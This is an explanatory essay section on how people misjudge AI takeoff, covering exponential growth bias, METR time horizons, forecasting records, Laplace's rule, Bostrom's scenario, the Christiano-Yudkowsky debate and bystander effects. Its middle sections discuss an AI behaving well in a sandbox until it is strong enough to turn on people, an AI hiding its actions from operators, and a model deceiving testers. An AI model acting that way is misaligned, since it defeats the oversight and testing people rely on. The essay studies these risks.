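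The type of chart also affects how much people underestimate exponential growth. In an experiment reported in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended epidemic curves during the pandemic. Their estimates were far too low on ordinary charts, especially when the epidemic was further along, and much more accurate on logarithmic charts, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor.

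In *On getting it right by being wrong* (2022), the legal scholar Hanjo Hamann argues that the 1975 experiment, which scientists cited more and more often during the pandemic, was flawed. Hamann doesn't dispute that people underestimate exponential growth, and the later experiments found the same underestimation by other methods.

### Correcting the error during the pandemic

Correcting the bias can change what people support, at least briefly. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020, when cases were rising very fast. In the first, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the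 growth, by 45.7% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

In the second study, half the participants first read three sentences explaining that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine that cases rise by the same number each day. These participants understood the growth more accurately than the other half and supported social distancing more.

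In the third study, participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half estimated it directly, and the others first estimated the number at four earlier points, three days apart. Those who went step by step gave final estimates 173% higher and were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. The higher estimates statistically accounted for the added support.

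The differences in support were statistically significant (*p* = 0.019 and 0.024), but participants gave their opinions right after the exercise, and the illness threatened them personally. Lammers and colleagues suspect that this threat made people easier to correct than in earlier experiments, where instructions had little effect. An AI takeoff seems more remote to most people, so the same lesson might have less effect.

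Even someone who calculated exponential growth correctly would have predicted too many American cases, because cases soon stopped doubling every three days as states shut down. Exponential growth bias is an error in extending a trend, and someone who avoids it can still be wrong about whether the trend will last.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind in AI is METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI system can complete, in terms of how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. They paid experienced professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, timed them, and gave AI models the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve in which the chance of success, *p*, falls as the human time, *t*, rises:

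*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *k* sets how sharply success falls off, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which *p* = ½. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve gives *p* = 0.8. The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. More recent estimates are closer to four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

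Suppose the horizon is one hour today and doubles every four months, but someone expects it to gain one hour every four months. After four months it is two hours, as they expected. After eight months it is four hours and they expect three, which hardly looks like a mistake. After a year it is eight hours and they expect four. After two years, or six doublings, it is 64 hours and they expect seven.

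Misjudging the rate can cause an error nearly as large as the one from exponential growth bias. Someone who multiplies correctly but uses the older doubling time of seven months gets about 11 hours after two years.

### How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their short-range predictions with what happened. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given these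 four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

This is weaker evidence of the bias than it seems. Scores on an ordinary test cannot keep growing exponentially because they cannot pass 100%, and a gold medal is a single event, so it has no growth curve to extend. The four outcomes also weren't independent, because all four depended on the same advances in language models.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies, so they were not wary of new technology in general. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The forecasters also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. On the 38 questions resolved so far, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and the group's combined forecasts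 did not clearly beat it either. The rule did well partly because many of the quantities changed slowly. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was unrelated to how large a risk they saw from AI by 2100, so the record doesn't show whose long-range views to trust.

People who expected fast progress predicted AI test results more accurately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Half of these forecasters expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was far from representative of the public.

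| Question | When forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

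The forecasts for research and mathematics were almost exact, though a new OpenAI model had already raised the mathematics score to 24% around the time of the survey. The forecast for repairing software was too high. Epoch AI concludes from some respondents' explanations that some guessed low on Cybench because they had not extended the existing trend, and others because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish results that made their models look dangerous. The first reason could reflect exponential growth bias, but the second is an argument about companies' incentives.

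Revenue was the one quantity in the table that could compound freely, and the forecasters got it badly wrong. Many of them accounted for compounding but assumed revenue would double or triple each year, when it actually grew about 4.8 times. They also started from an outdated figure.

Some forecasts were too bold. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI research automating itself within a few years. It forecast that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. Commenters in a forum thread by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the best score that month was about 75%, and it was still below 85% at the end of the year. One of the scenario's curves also put the 80% time horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was an hour and a half the following April.

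### What the public and experts expected in 2026

In the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in April and May 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

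The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Reaching eight hours takes about 2.4 doublings, which is ten months at one doubling every four months and 17 months at one every seven. Anyone who expected either trend to continue should have answered 2027. The last doubling added 0.75 hours, and someone who expected each later step to add the same amount would have answered 2029 with four-month steps or 2031 with seven-month steps. The experts' answer of 2030 roughly matches this linear extrapolation, but someone who understood compounding and expected progress to slow could also have given it.

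The public's answer of 2037 for an eight-hour horizon is later than even linear growth would imply. The median member of the public expected a horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026, close to the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. That means doubling from 1.5 hours in eight months. If the horizon then gained only another 1.5 hours every eight months, it would reach eight hours in 2029. Progress would have to slow a great deal for this to take until 2037. Exponential growth bias can explain part of the delay, but many respondents must have expected AI to stall, or given two quick answers without comparing them.

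The short-range forecasts soon looked low. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results. The model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

The panel's dates for artificial general intelligence are much later. The definition requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system existed before 2100. If it did, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Someone can expect AI to do eight-hour software tasks by 2030 and still think that outperforming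 professionals in every occupation will take decades longer, because the last few occupations may be the hardest.

Experts and superforecasters are also changing their minds faster than the public. Superforecasters who had answered nine months earlier moved up by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040. Experts moved up by 0.20 points, and the public moved by 0.07.

Even specialists in measuring AI have been surprised. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, from August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Zvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher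 Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. These people work with exponential curves every day, so a bias against seeing exponential growth is an unlikely explanation. They probably thought, with good reason, that AI's help with code would not speed up research as a whole by much. METR's estimate also ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so the top of Greenblatt's range may have been right.

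### Whether the growth is exponential at all

Expecting AI to progress more slowly than an exponential trend predicts is a mistake only if growth stays exponential. Many processes that grow exponentially at first, including epidemics, turn out to follow an S-shaped curve, which steepens up to an inflection point and then levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Their curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow.

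A curve of this kind reaches its inflection point at half its final height. The best models around that date had horizons of 1.5 to 2 hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. Claude Mythos Preview exceeded that ceiling within months. Its 80% horizon alone was over three hours, and a model's 50% horizon is always longer. GPT-5's 50% horizon was more than five times its 80% horizon.

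Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats AI's ability as two S-curves multiplied together, one for the basic language model and one for the training that teaches it to reason at length before answering. They prove that the product of several such curves can keep climbing steeply as long as a new technology takes off while an older one levels off, and that it flattens once the last one does. In their fit, basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Without another breakthrough, progress would then level off. Up to about July 2026 this forecast is nearly the same as METR's, so the results from May could not distinguish between the two.

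Their curves fit the existing data more closely than METR's exponential, but their main model has more parameters, and they did not test either on held-out data. They called continued exponential growth plausible and offered their model as an alternative. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* replies that the first part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. Until growth visibly slows, small differences in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

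Evidence from after July favours continued growth so far. METR's study of Anthropic included models that the company had not released. On Anthropic's own index of test results, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

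A few months of growth cannot rule out the second model. Ge and colleagues allow for new breakthroughs, and AI that speeds up AI research could be one. But it is now harder to argue from the data alone that progress is levelling off.

### How well the horizon measures progress

METR's tasks have become too short to measure the best models. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to METR, the January 2026 version of its suite had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took a person eight hours or more. If a model solves nearly every task, its remaining failures are weak evidence of how much longer a task it could manage.

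The estimates are also uncertain below that limit. In a March 2026 note, METR wrote that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a possible range of 0% to 60%. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people's failed attempts would instead raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, so the growth rate is better established than any single horizon.

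Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier growth may have been easier than it looks on the chart.

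The trend's implications for real work are even less certain. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR says that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a newcomer, not for someone who knows the project. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR reported in January 2026 that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is widening. He reports, from OpenAI's internal data, that the horizon for real research tasks at the company grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart predict.

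On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A takeoff would probably require AI to get good at this kind of judgement, such as deciding which research is worth doing. There is no long record of progress in such judgement yet, so a person who declines to predict it from progress in coding is not making the mistake that Wagenaar and Sagaria found.

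## How a record without disaster builds confidence

People extrapolate from AI's safety record as well as from its growing ability. If AI keeps getting more capable and nothing terrible happens, each year seems to give more reason to trust the next system. This is sensible with most technologies. A bridge that has carried traffic for fifty years, for example, will probably not fall tomorrow. But a long record without disaster can make people confident even about a system unlike any before it, which recursive self-improvement might produce.

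### Bostrom's scenario

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes an imagined future in which AI's improving safety record leads people to trust a dangerous system. AI spreads into trains, cars, factories and weapons. Occasionally something goes wrong, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic, and investigators blame the AI's poor judgement. Some people call for regulation, others for smarter systems. The smarter systems do have fewer accidents, so people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Researchers then build a "seed AI", which can improve itself, and test it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Its behaviour inspires more confidence as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out, and disaster follows.

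By then, Bostrom writes, anyone still worried would have a lot to argue against. Earlier alarmists would have been wrong repeatedly, the data would show AI becoming more reliable, and the new system would have passed its tests. Large industries, scientific careers and national security would depend on AI. Researchers would have worked towards this point for most of a century and would be unlikely to stop.

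Some of these reasons for confidence are much better than others. Past false alarms are fair evidence about the judgement of the people who raised them, but weaker evidence about a new kind of system. The size of the industry and the effort already spent help explain why the work would continue, but they have no bearing on whether it is safe.

The trend towards fewer accidents is better evidence, but Bostrom argues that it could reverse as AI becomes more capable. A weak AI does harm mostly by making mistakes, and it makes fewer of them as it becomes more intelligent. A very capable AI could also do harm by skilfully pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and more intelligence would make that harm worse.

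The sandbox tests could mislead for a related reason. An AI might behave well only because it is too weak to gain anything by behaving badly, and then change once it is stronger. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn. The AI need not have planned it from the start. In his example, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Once it is capable enough, it finds that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain works better.

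Bostrom's scenario shows that confidence could grow along with danger, but not how likely this is. Real AI may also never have such a reassuring record. The break-ins that AI agents carried out in 2026 don't fit well with the scenario's trend towards ever safer machines.

### How much a clean record is worth

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the rule of succession, shows how much confidence a clean record can justify. Suppose every deployment of AI has the same unknown chance of causing serious harm, and that before the first one we consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance that *n* deployments in a row are harmless is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance that *n* + 1 are harmless is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next deployment is harmless after *n* harmless ones, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n*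 + 2). The chance that it does harm is therefore

1/(*n* + 2).

After 98 harmless deployments, this comes to 1/100, or 1%. After 998 it is 0.1%.

The calculation works only if the next system is like the earlier ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it differs so much that the record is no evidence about it. If it does, Laplace's rule starts again from *n* = 0 and gives a 50% chance of harm. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. Another 900 harmless deployments of the older systems would lower this only to about 5.1%, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the new system is different. The starting figure of 50% is crude. With 5% in its place, the overall chance would be 1.4%, still higher than the 1% based on the record alone.

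Recursive self-improvement makes such a difference more likely, because each system would help design its successor and the changes could be large. Counting deployments can also mislead, because if a flaw appears only in conditions the model has not encountered, even a million ordinary conversations will not reveal it.

A treacherous turn would weaken the evidence further. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a system would turn on people once it was strong enough, and that until then it would behave exactly like a harmless one. Its good behaviour then gives us no information, and after 98 harmless deployments the chance is still 10%. But if a treacherous system would give itself away in one deployment out of 50, a clean record of 98 would cut the chance to about 1.5%. How much a clean record should reassure us therefore depends on how likely a dangerous system is to reveal itself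 early. Someone who says that good behaviour can never reassure us needs some other reason to think the danger exists.

### Faults that people learn to accept

A record can look cleaner than it is if people stop worrying about faults that haven't caused a disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the joints' designers did not expect hot gas to burn the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found a damaged ring. They studied it and judged that the joint would hold, and the flights continued. As more rings came back damaged but no shuttle was lost, engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

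Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers largely followed the safety rules, and each decision looked reasonable given the ones before it. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

All 24 space shuttle flights before the *Challenger* accident had returned safely. By Laplace's rule, that record still left a 1 in 26 chance, or about 4%, of losing the next shuttle. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The managers were far more confident than 24 flights could justify, even for a launch in good weather. *Challenger* launched in much colder weather than any earlier flight, and the rubber seals in its boosters worked poorly in the cold. The night before,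 engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching, but their managers overruled them.

An AI company could make the same mistake if it found that its model sometimes deceived testers, released it anyway, and saw no harm follow. Under Laplace's rule, that release would count as a success, just as a flight with a burned ring does. We remember the *Challenger* because it was destroyed, but engineers tolerate known faults in most complicated machines and are usually right to, so a tolerated fault does not by itself mean that disaster is coming.

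### Christiano's case for an obvious approach

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once ran a team at OpenAI, expects people to get much better warning than Bostrom's scenario allows. In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), he argued that AI would transform the world before the most dangerous systems existed, and that its importance would be obvious by then.

Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Growth would rise from about 3% a year to an average of 19% over the four years, and only later to 100%. Even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history.

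Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be extremely useful, so people would use it and the economy would change. He expects AI's usefulness to rise more steadily than it did between chimpanzees and humans, who have similar brains even though only humans changed the world. His reason is that developers are trying to make AI useful, while evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. "Incredibly powerful AI will emerge in a world where crazy stuff is already happening", he wrote, and he thought everyone would probably be alarmed by then.

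Small failures would also teach people how to prevent large ones. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first "critical" try, but says people can learn from experiments and failures before then. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, gave a similar reason for optimism in AI Impacts' *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*. He argued that if progress is gradual, AI systems will probably fail in less serious ways before they fail in ways that threaten extinction, and developers can correct them as they go.

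Christiano did not think a warning would guarantee safety. He wrote in 2018 that even a slow takeoff would take only a few years, and that people could easily fail to cope with it unless they prepared in advance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, responded to the essay in a chat published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He agreed that there would be earlier versions of powerful AI but denied that they would have nearly as much effect. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but of little use. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew the same way at a fifth of the speed. He expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until the end, partly because regulation would keep weaker AI from changing the economy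 much.

Yudkowsky also doubted that small failures would reveal the danger. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to do nothing suspicious, since its operators might catch it. A still weaker AI might only partly understand its situation and avoid some of the actions its operators disliked. He expected most operators to mistake this for good behaviour. He and Christiano disagree about how often a dangerous system shows that it is dangerous while it is still weak, which is the quantity that mattered in the calculation above.

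Yudkowsky cited Covid as evidence that people might see a crisis and still respond badly. He said that regulators kept to their leisurely pace and that rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. But governments also closed schools and businesses on a scale that few people would have predicted in 2019. The pandemic is better evidence that alarmed people may take the wrong measures than that they will ignore an obvious threat.

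People outside AI companies may also get less warning than those inside. In a forum discussion, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, pictures AI's cognitive abilities growing rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029. She thinks a graph of physical technology would better show how takeoff would feel to outsiders than a graph of those abilities. If machines and factories change later than software, much of what Christiano expects people to notice will arrive late.

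### No clear moment to refuse

Gradual change could create a different problem because people might never have a clear occasion to say no. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and AI systems never conspire to take power.

Their argument starts with two reasons why economies and governments serve people. People deliberately steer both by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, this second kind of influence shrinks. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

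Each step would make sense to whoever took it. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that did not. People would spend less on learning skills that AI was about to master, which would make them more dependent on AI. Companies made richer by AI could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, weakening attempts to stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice and coordinate to prevent this.

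The record might look excellent even as people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage at which the economy grows quickly and people are richer than before, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. They also show a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Before the collapse, workers would have years of rising pay as evidence that AI was good for them. The loss of influence would be even harder to see if people compared their situation only with the recent past.

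Christiano had a similar worry. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he wrote that there might be no single point when people agreed that things had gone wrong. He could consistently expect that everyone will see AI transforming the world but that they won't agree on when to stop it.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument works only if the pressure to adopt AI is stronger than every attempt to resist it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says they often assume uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crash, a strict law or a serious accident could interrupt that progress and give people a chance to reconsider. Societies have limited profitable activities before, including child labour, though they still depended on human workers and voters then. The forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that slow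 takeoff is more likely to end well overall, though it is not clearly safer in every respect.

### What people should believe if each view is right

The three views imply different beliefs as AI advances.

| Stage | Bostrom's scenario | Christiano's view | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is useful but limited | Accidents cause debate, and most people think better AI is the remedy | People disagree, because the evidence is still unclear | People welcome the benefits and pay little attention to their growing dependence |
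| AI does much of the work in research and the economy | Confidence grows, and those who warned lose credibility | Nearly everyone accepts that AI is transforming the world, and failures make people more careful | Many people may worry, but companies and governments find it too costly to hold back |
| Superintelligence is close | Developers trust their tests and go ahead | Alarm is widespread, though the response may still be poor | People may be prosperous, but no longer have the influence to change course |

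If people worry less as AI becomes more powerful, that would support Bostrom's scenario. If they worry more and safeguards then become stricter, that would support Christiano, who thought growing worry was more likely than researchers at Yudkowsky's institute did, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. If worry and dependence on AI grow together and little changes, Kulveit and colleagues look closer to right. But public opinion can only partly test Bostrom's scenario, because its last step requires the developers to be confident, and they may be confident when the public is not.

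### Whether using AI makes people less worried

If an uneventful record reassures people, those who use AI regularly should be less worried than those who never use it. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* ("Artificial intelligence entered the 10 greatest fears for the first time") reports such a difference in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which questioned 1,221 adults from 7 to 21 April 2026. Among people who used AI at least once a week, 46% were afraid or very afraid that it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of those who never used it.

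The difference is a correlation and does not show that using AI reduces fear. People who were already less afraid of AI may have been more willing to use it. In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), reporter David Brancaccio raised both possibilities and said he could not tell from the data which was right. The size of the gap is also uncertain. The survey's margin of error was 3.79 percentage points for the whole sample and is larger for smaller groups. If each group had about 400 people, the margin on the difference between them would be roughly nine points, about as large as the gap.

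Even if using AI does reduce this fear, a large share of users (46%) are still worried. Using AI also may not make people doubt that superintelligence is near. Someone who works with AI every day could stop worrying about elections and become more convinced that machines will soon do most research.

Americans as a group have not become less worried about AI as they have used it more. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured, and that a slight majority thought it was developing faster than they had expected. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It was 52% again in June 2026, in a survey of 3,488 people with a margin of error of 1.8 points. If regular use greatly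 reduced concern, that share should have fallen as AI spread. Regular use may still calm people somewhat, since bad news about AI could have worried users and non-users alike over the same years.

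## How people take their cue from one another

About half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, yet most of them carry on much as before. One possible reason is that people look to each other to decide how seriously to take a danger. If everyone hides their worry while checking how the others react, each person sees a calm crowd. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view that each wrongly thinks the others don't share.

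### The smoke-filled room

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published the best-known experiment on how people take their cue from one another in 1968. They left students in a room to fill in a questionnaire, then piped in smoke through a wall vent. Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) went to report it. Ten others each sat with two actors, who glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires. Only one of those ten reported it. The rest stayed, coughing and waving the smoke away from their faces.

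Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants. Someone reported the smoke in only three of the groups (38%). Of the people tested alone, 25% didn't report it, so if each person in a group had been as likely to report it as someone alone, at least one person would have done so in more than 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Only one of the 24 people reported the smoke in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant.

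Latané and Darley thought that people took the others' calm as a sign that the smoke was harmless. People may instead have suspected a fire but been afraid of looking foolish. Similarly, other people's calm might change what someone believes about an AI takeoff, or only what they are willing to say and do.

Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, ran a similar experiment with a fire alarm and no smoke. Participants thought they were in a study of visual attention. Ten minutes into the task, a siren sounded and lights flashed. In the real room, 17 of 25 people left when they were alone, but only 3 of 25 left when an actor beside them ignored the alarm. When the actor walked out, 23 of 25 left too. The pattern was similar in a virtual copy of the room, although a passive companion had less influence there.

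After the alarm was over, participants rated how much risk they had felt. The ratings did not differ significantly between people with a passive companion and the others, and they did not help predict who had left. This suggests that the companion changed what people did more than what they believed, which fits the embarrassment explanation better. But participants may not have remembered accurately how they felt.

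### When bystanders help

Bystanders usually have less influence than in the smoke experiment. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results on whether people help in an emergency, from studies with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of the typical spread between individuals (*g* = −0.35). The reduction was smaller when the situation was clearly dangerous, and also when the other bystanders were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing.

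An earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, shows that when danger is clear, people with company can be almost as likely to help as people who are alone. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of people who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%.

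Groups of bystanders in the street also respond more often than the students in the smoke experiment did. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites an analysis of security-camera footage of public violence in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten incidents. But when enough people are present, someone will probably step in even if each person is less likely to do so than they would be alone.

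People may also do nothing because they expect someone else to act. In an experiment described in a Macmillan psychology textbook, participants heard another person apparently having a seizure. Everyone who thought they were the only listener got up to help, 85% of them within a minute. Of those who thought four others were listening, only 31% had tried to help by the time the seizure ended. They couldn't see the other listeners, so they weren't copying anyone's calm. Someone who believes AI is dangerous could likewise do nothing because they assume experts or governments are dealing with it.

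The signs of an AI takeoff are more like smoke from a vent than a violent man, because people can reasonably disagree about what they are seeing. That ambiguity should make them rely more on each other. But people have had years to discuss AI, whereas the students in the smoke experiment had a few minutes and mostly sat in silence. The Macmillan textbook cites a 1973 study showing that bystanders who can communicate are not paralysed in this way.

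### Yudkowsky on the missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He argues that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, because alarms often ring when there is no fire. Yet people have no trouble leaving a building when an alarm rings. He explains that the alarm creates common knowledge, meaning something that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Once it rings, nobody risks embarrassment by walking out.

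He then argues that when people feel uneasy about reacting to an uncertain danger, they are actually worried about what others will think, but mistake this for doubt about whether the danger is real. He suggests checking this by comparing two imagined cases. In the first, you give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years. In the second, everyone else gives it the same chance and agrees on what to do about it. If acting feels much easier in the second case, your hesitation was not really about the date.

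Yudkowsky argued that AI will never provide a signal that everyone accepts. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people closest to an invention can be this wrong, everyone else will know even less. AI researchers had said they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it, once their work stopped feeling difficult, or once AI impressed them with its intelligence, for example in conversation. Yudkowsky thought these things would happen only when AGI was nearly finished or already existed. People could dismiss any earlier milestone by saying the task had turned out to be easier than expected, so anyone who waits for a clear signal will wait too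 long.

Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who called AGI distant had thought it through. At a conference, he asked a panel of them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists gave tentative answers, one of which was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. He also cited a survey of 352 AI researchers. One group gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group, asked when machines could take over every occupation, said 121 years. Yudkowsky thought the researchers were giving whatever answer sounded respectable. But the second group had first estimated dates for several specific jobs, and may have chosen a later date for all occupations to be consistent with those estimates.

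Yudkowsky's conclusion that there will never be an alarm is stronger than his evidence. He picked two examples, Wright and Fermi, but other experts have expected inventions much too early, as Good did with the ultraintelligent machine. Some of what Yudkowsky expected has also turned out differently. He thought that heads of major AI groups would still be ridiculing fears of catastrophe when AGI was almost complete, but several of them signed a statement about the risk of extinction in 2023. Chatbots became impressive in conversation, but most experts did not conclude that AGI had arrived. He has been closer to right that no result would settle the argument, as the dispute over GPT-6 Astra showed.

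### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, answered Yudkowsky in her 2021 essay "Beyond fire alarms". She tentatively accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious in public than they should be, but she doesn't think people escape dangers by waiting for a signal that makes it safe to react.

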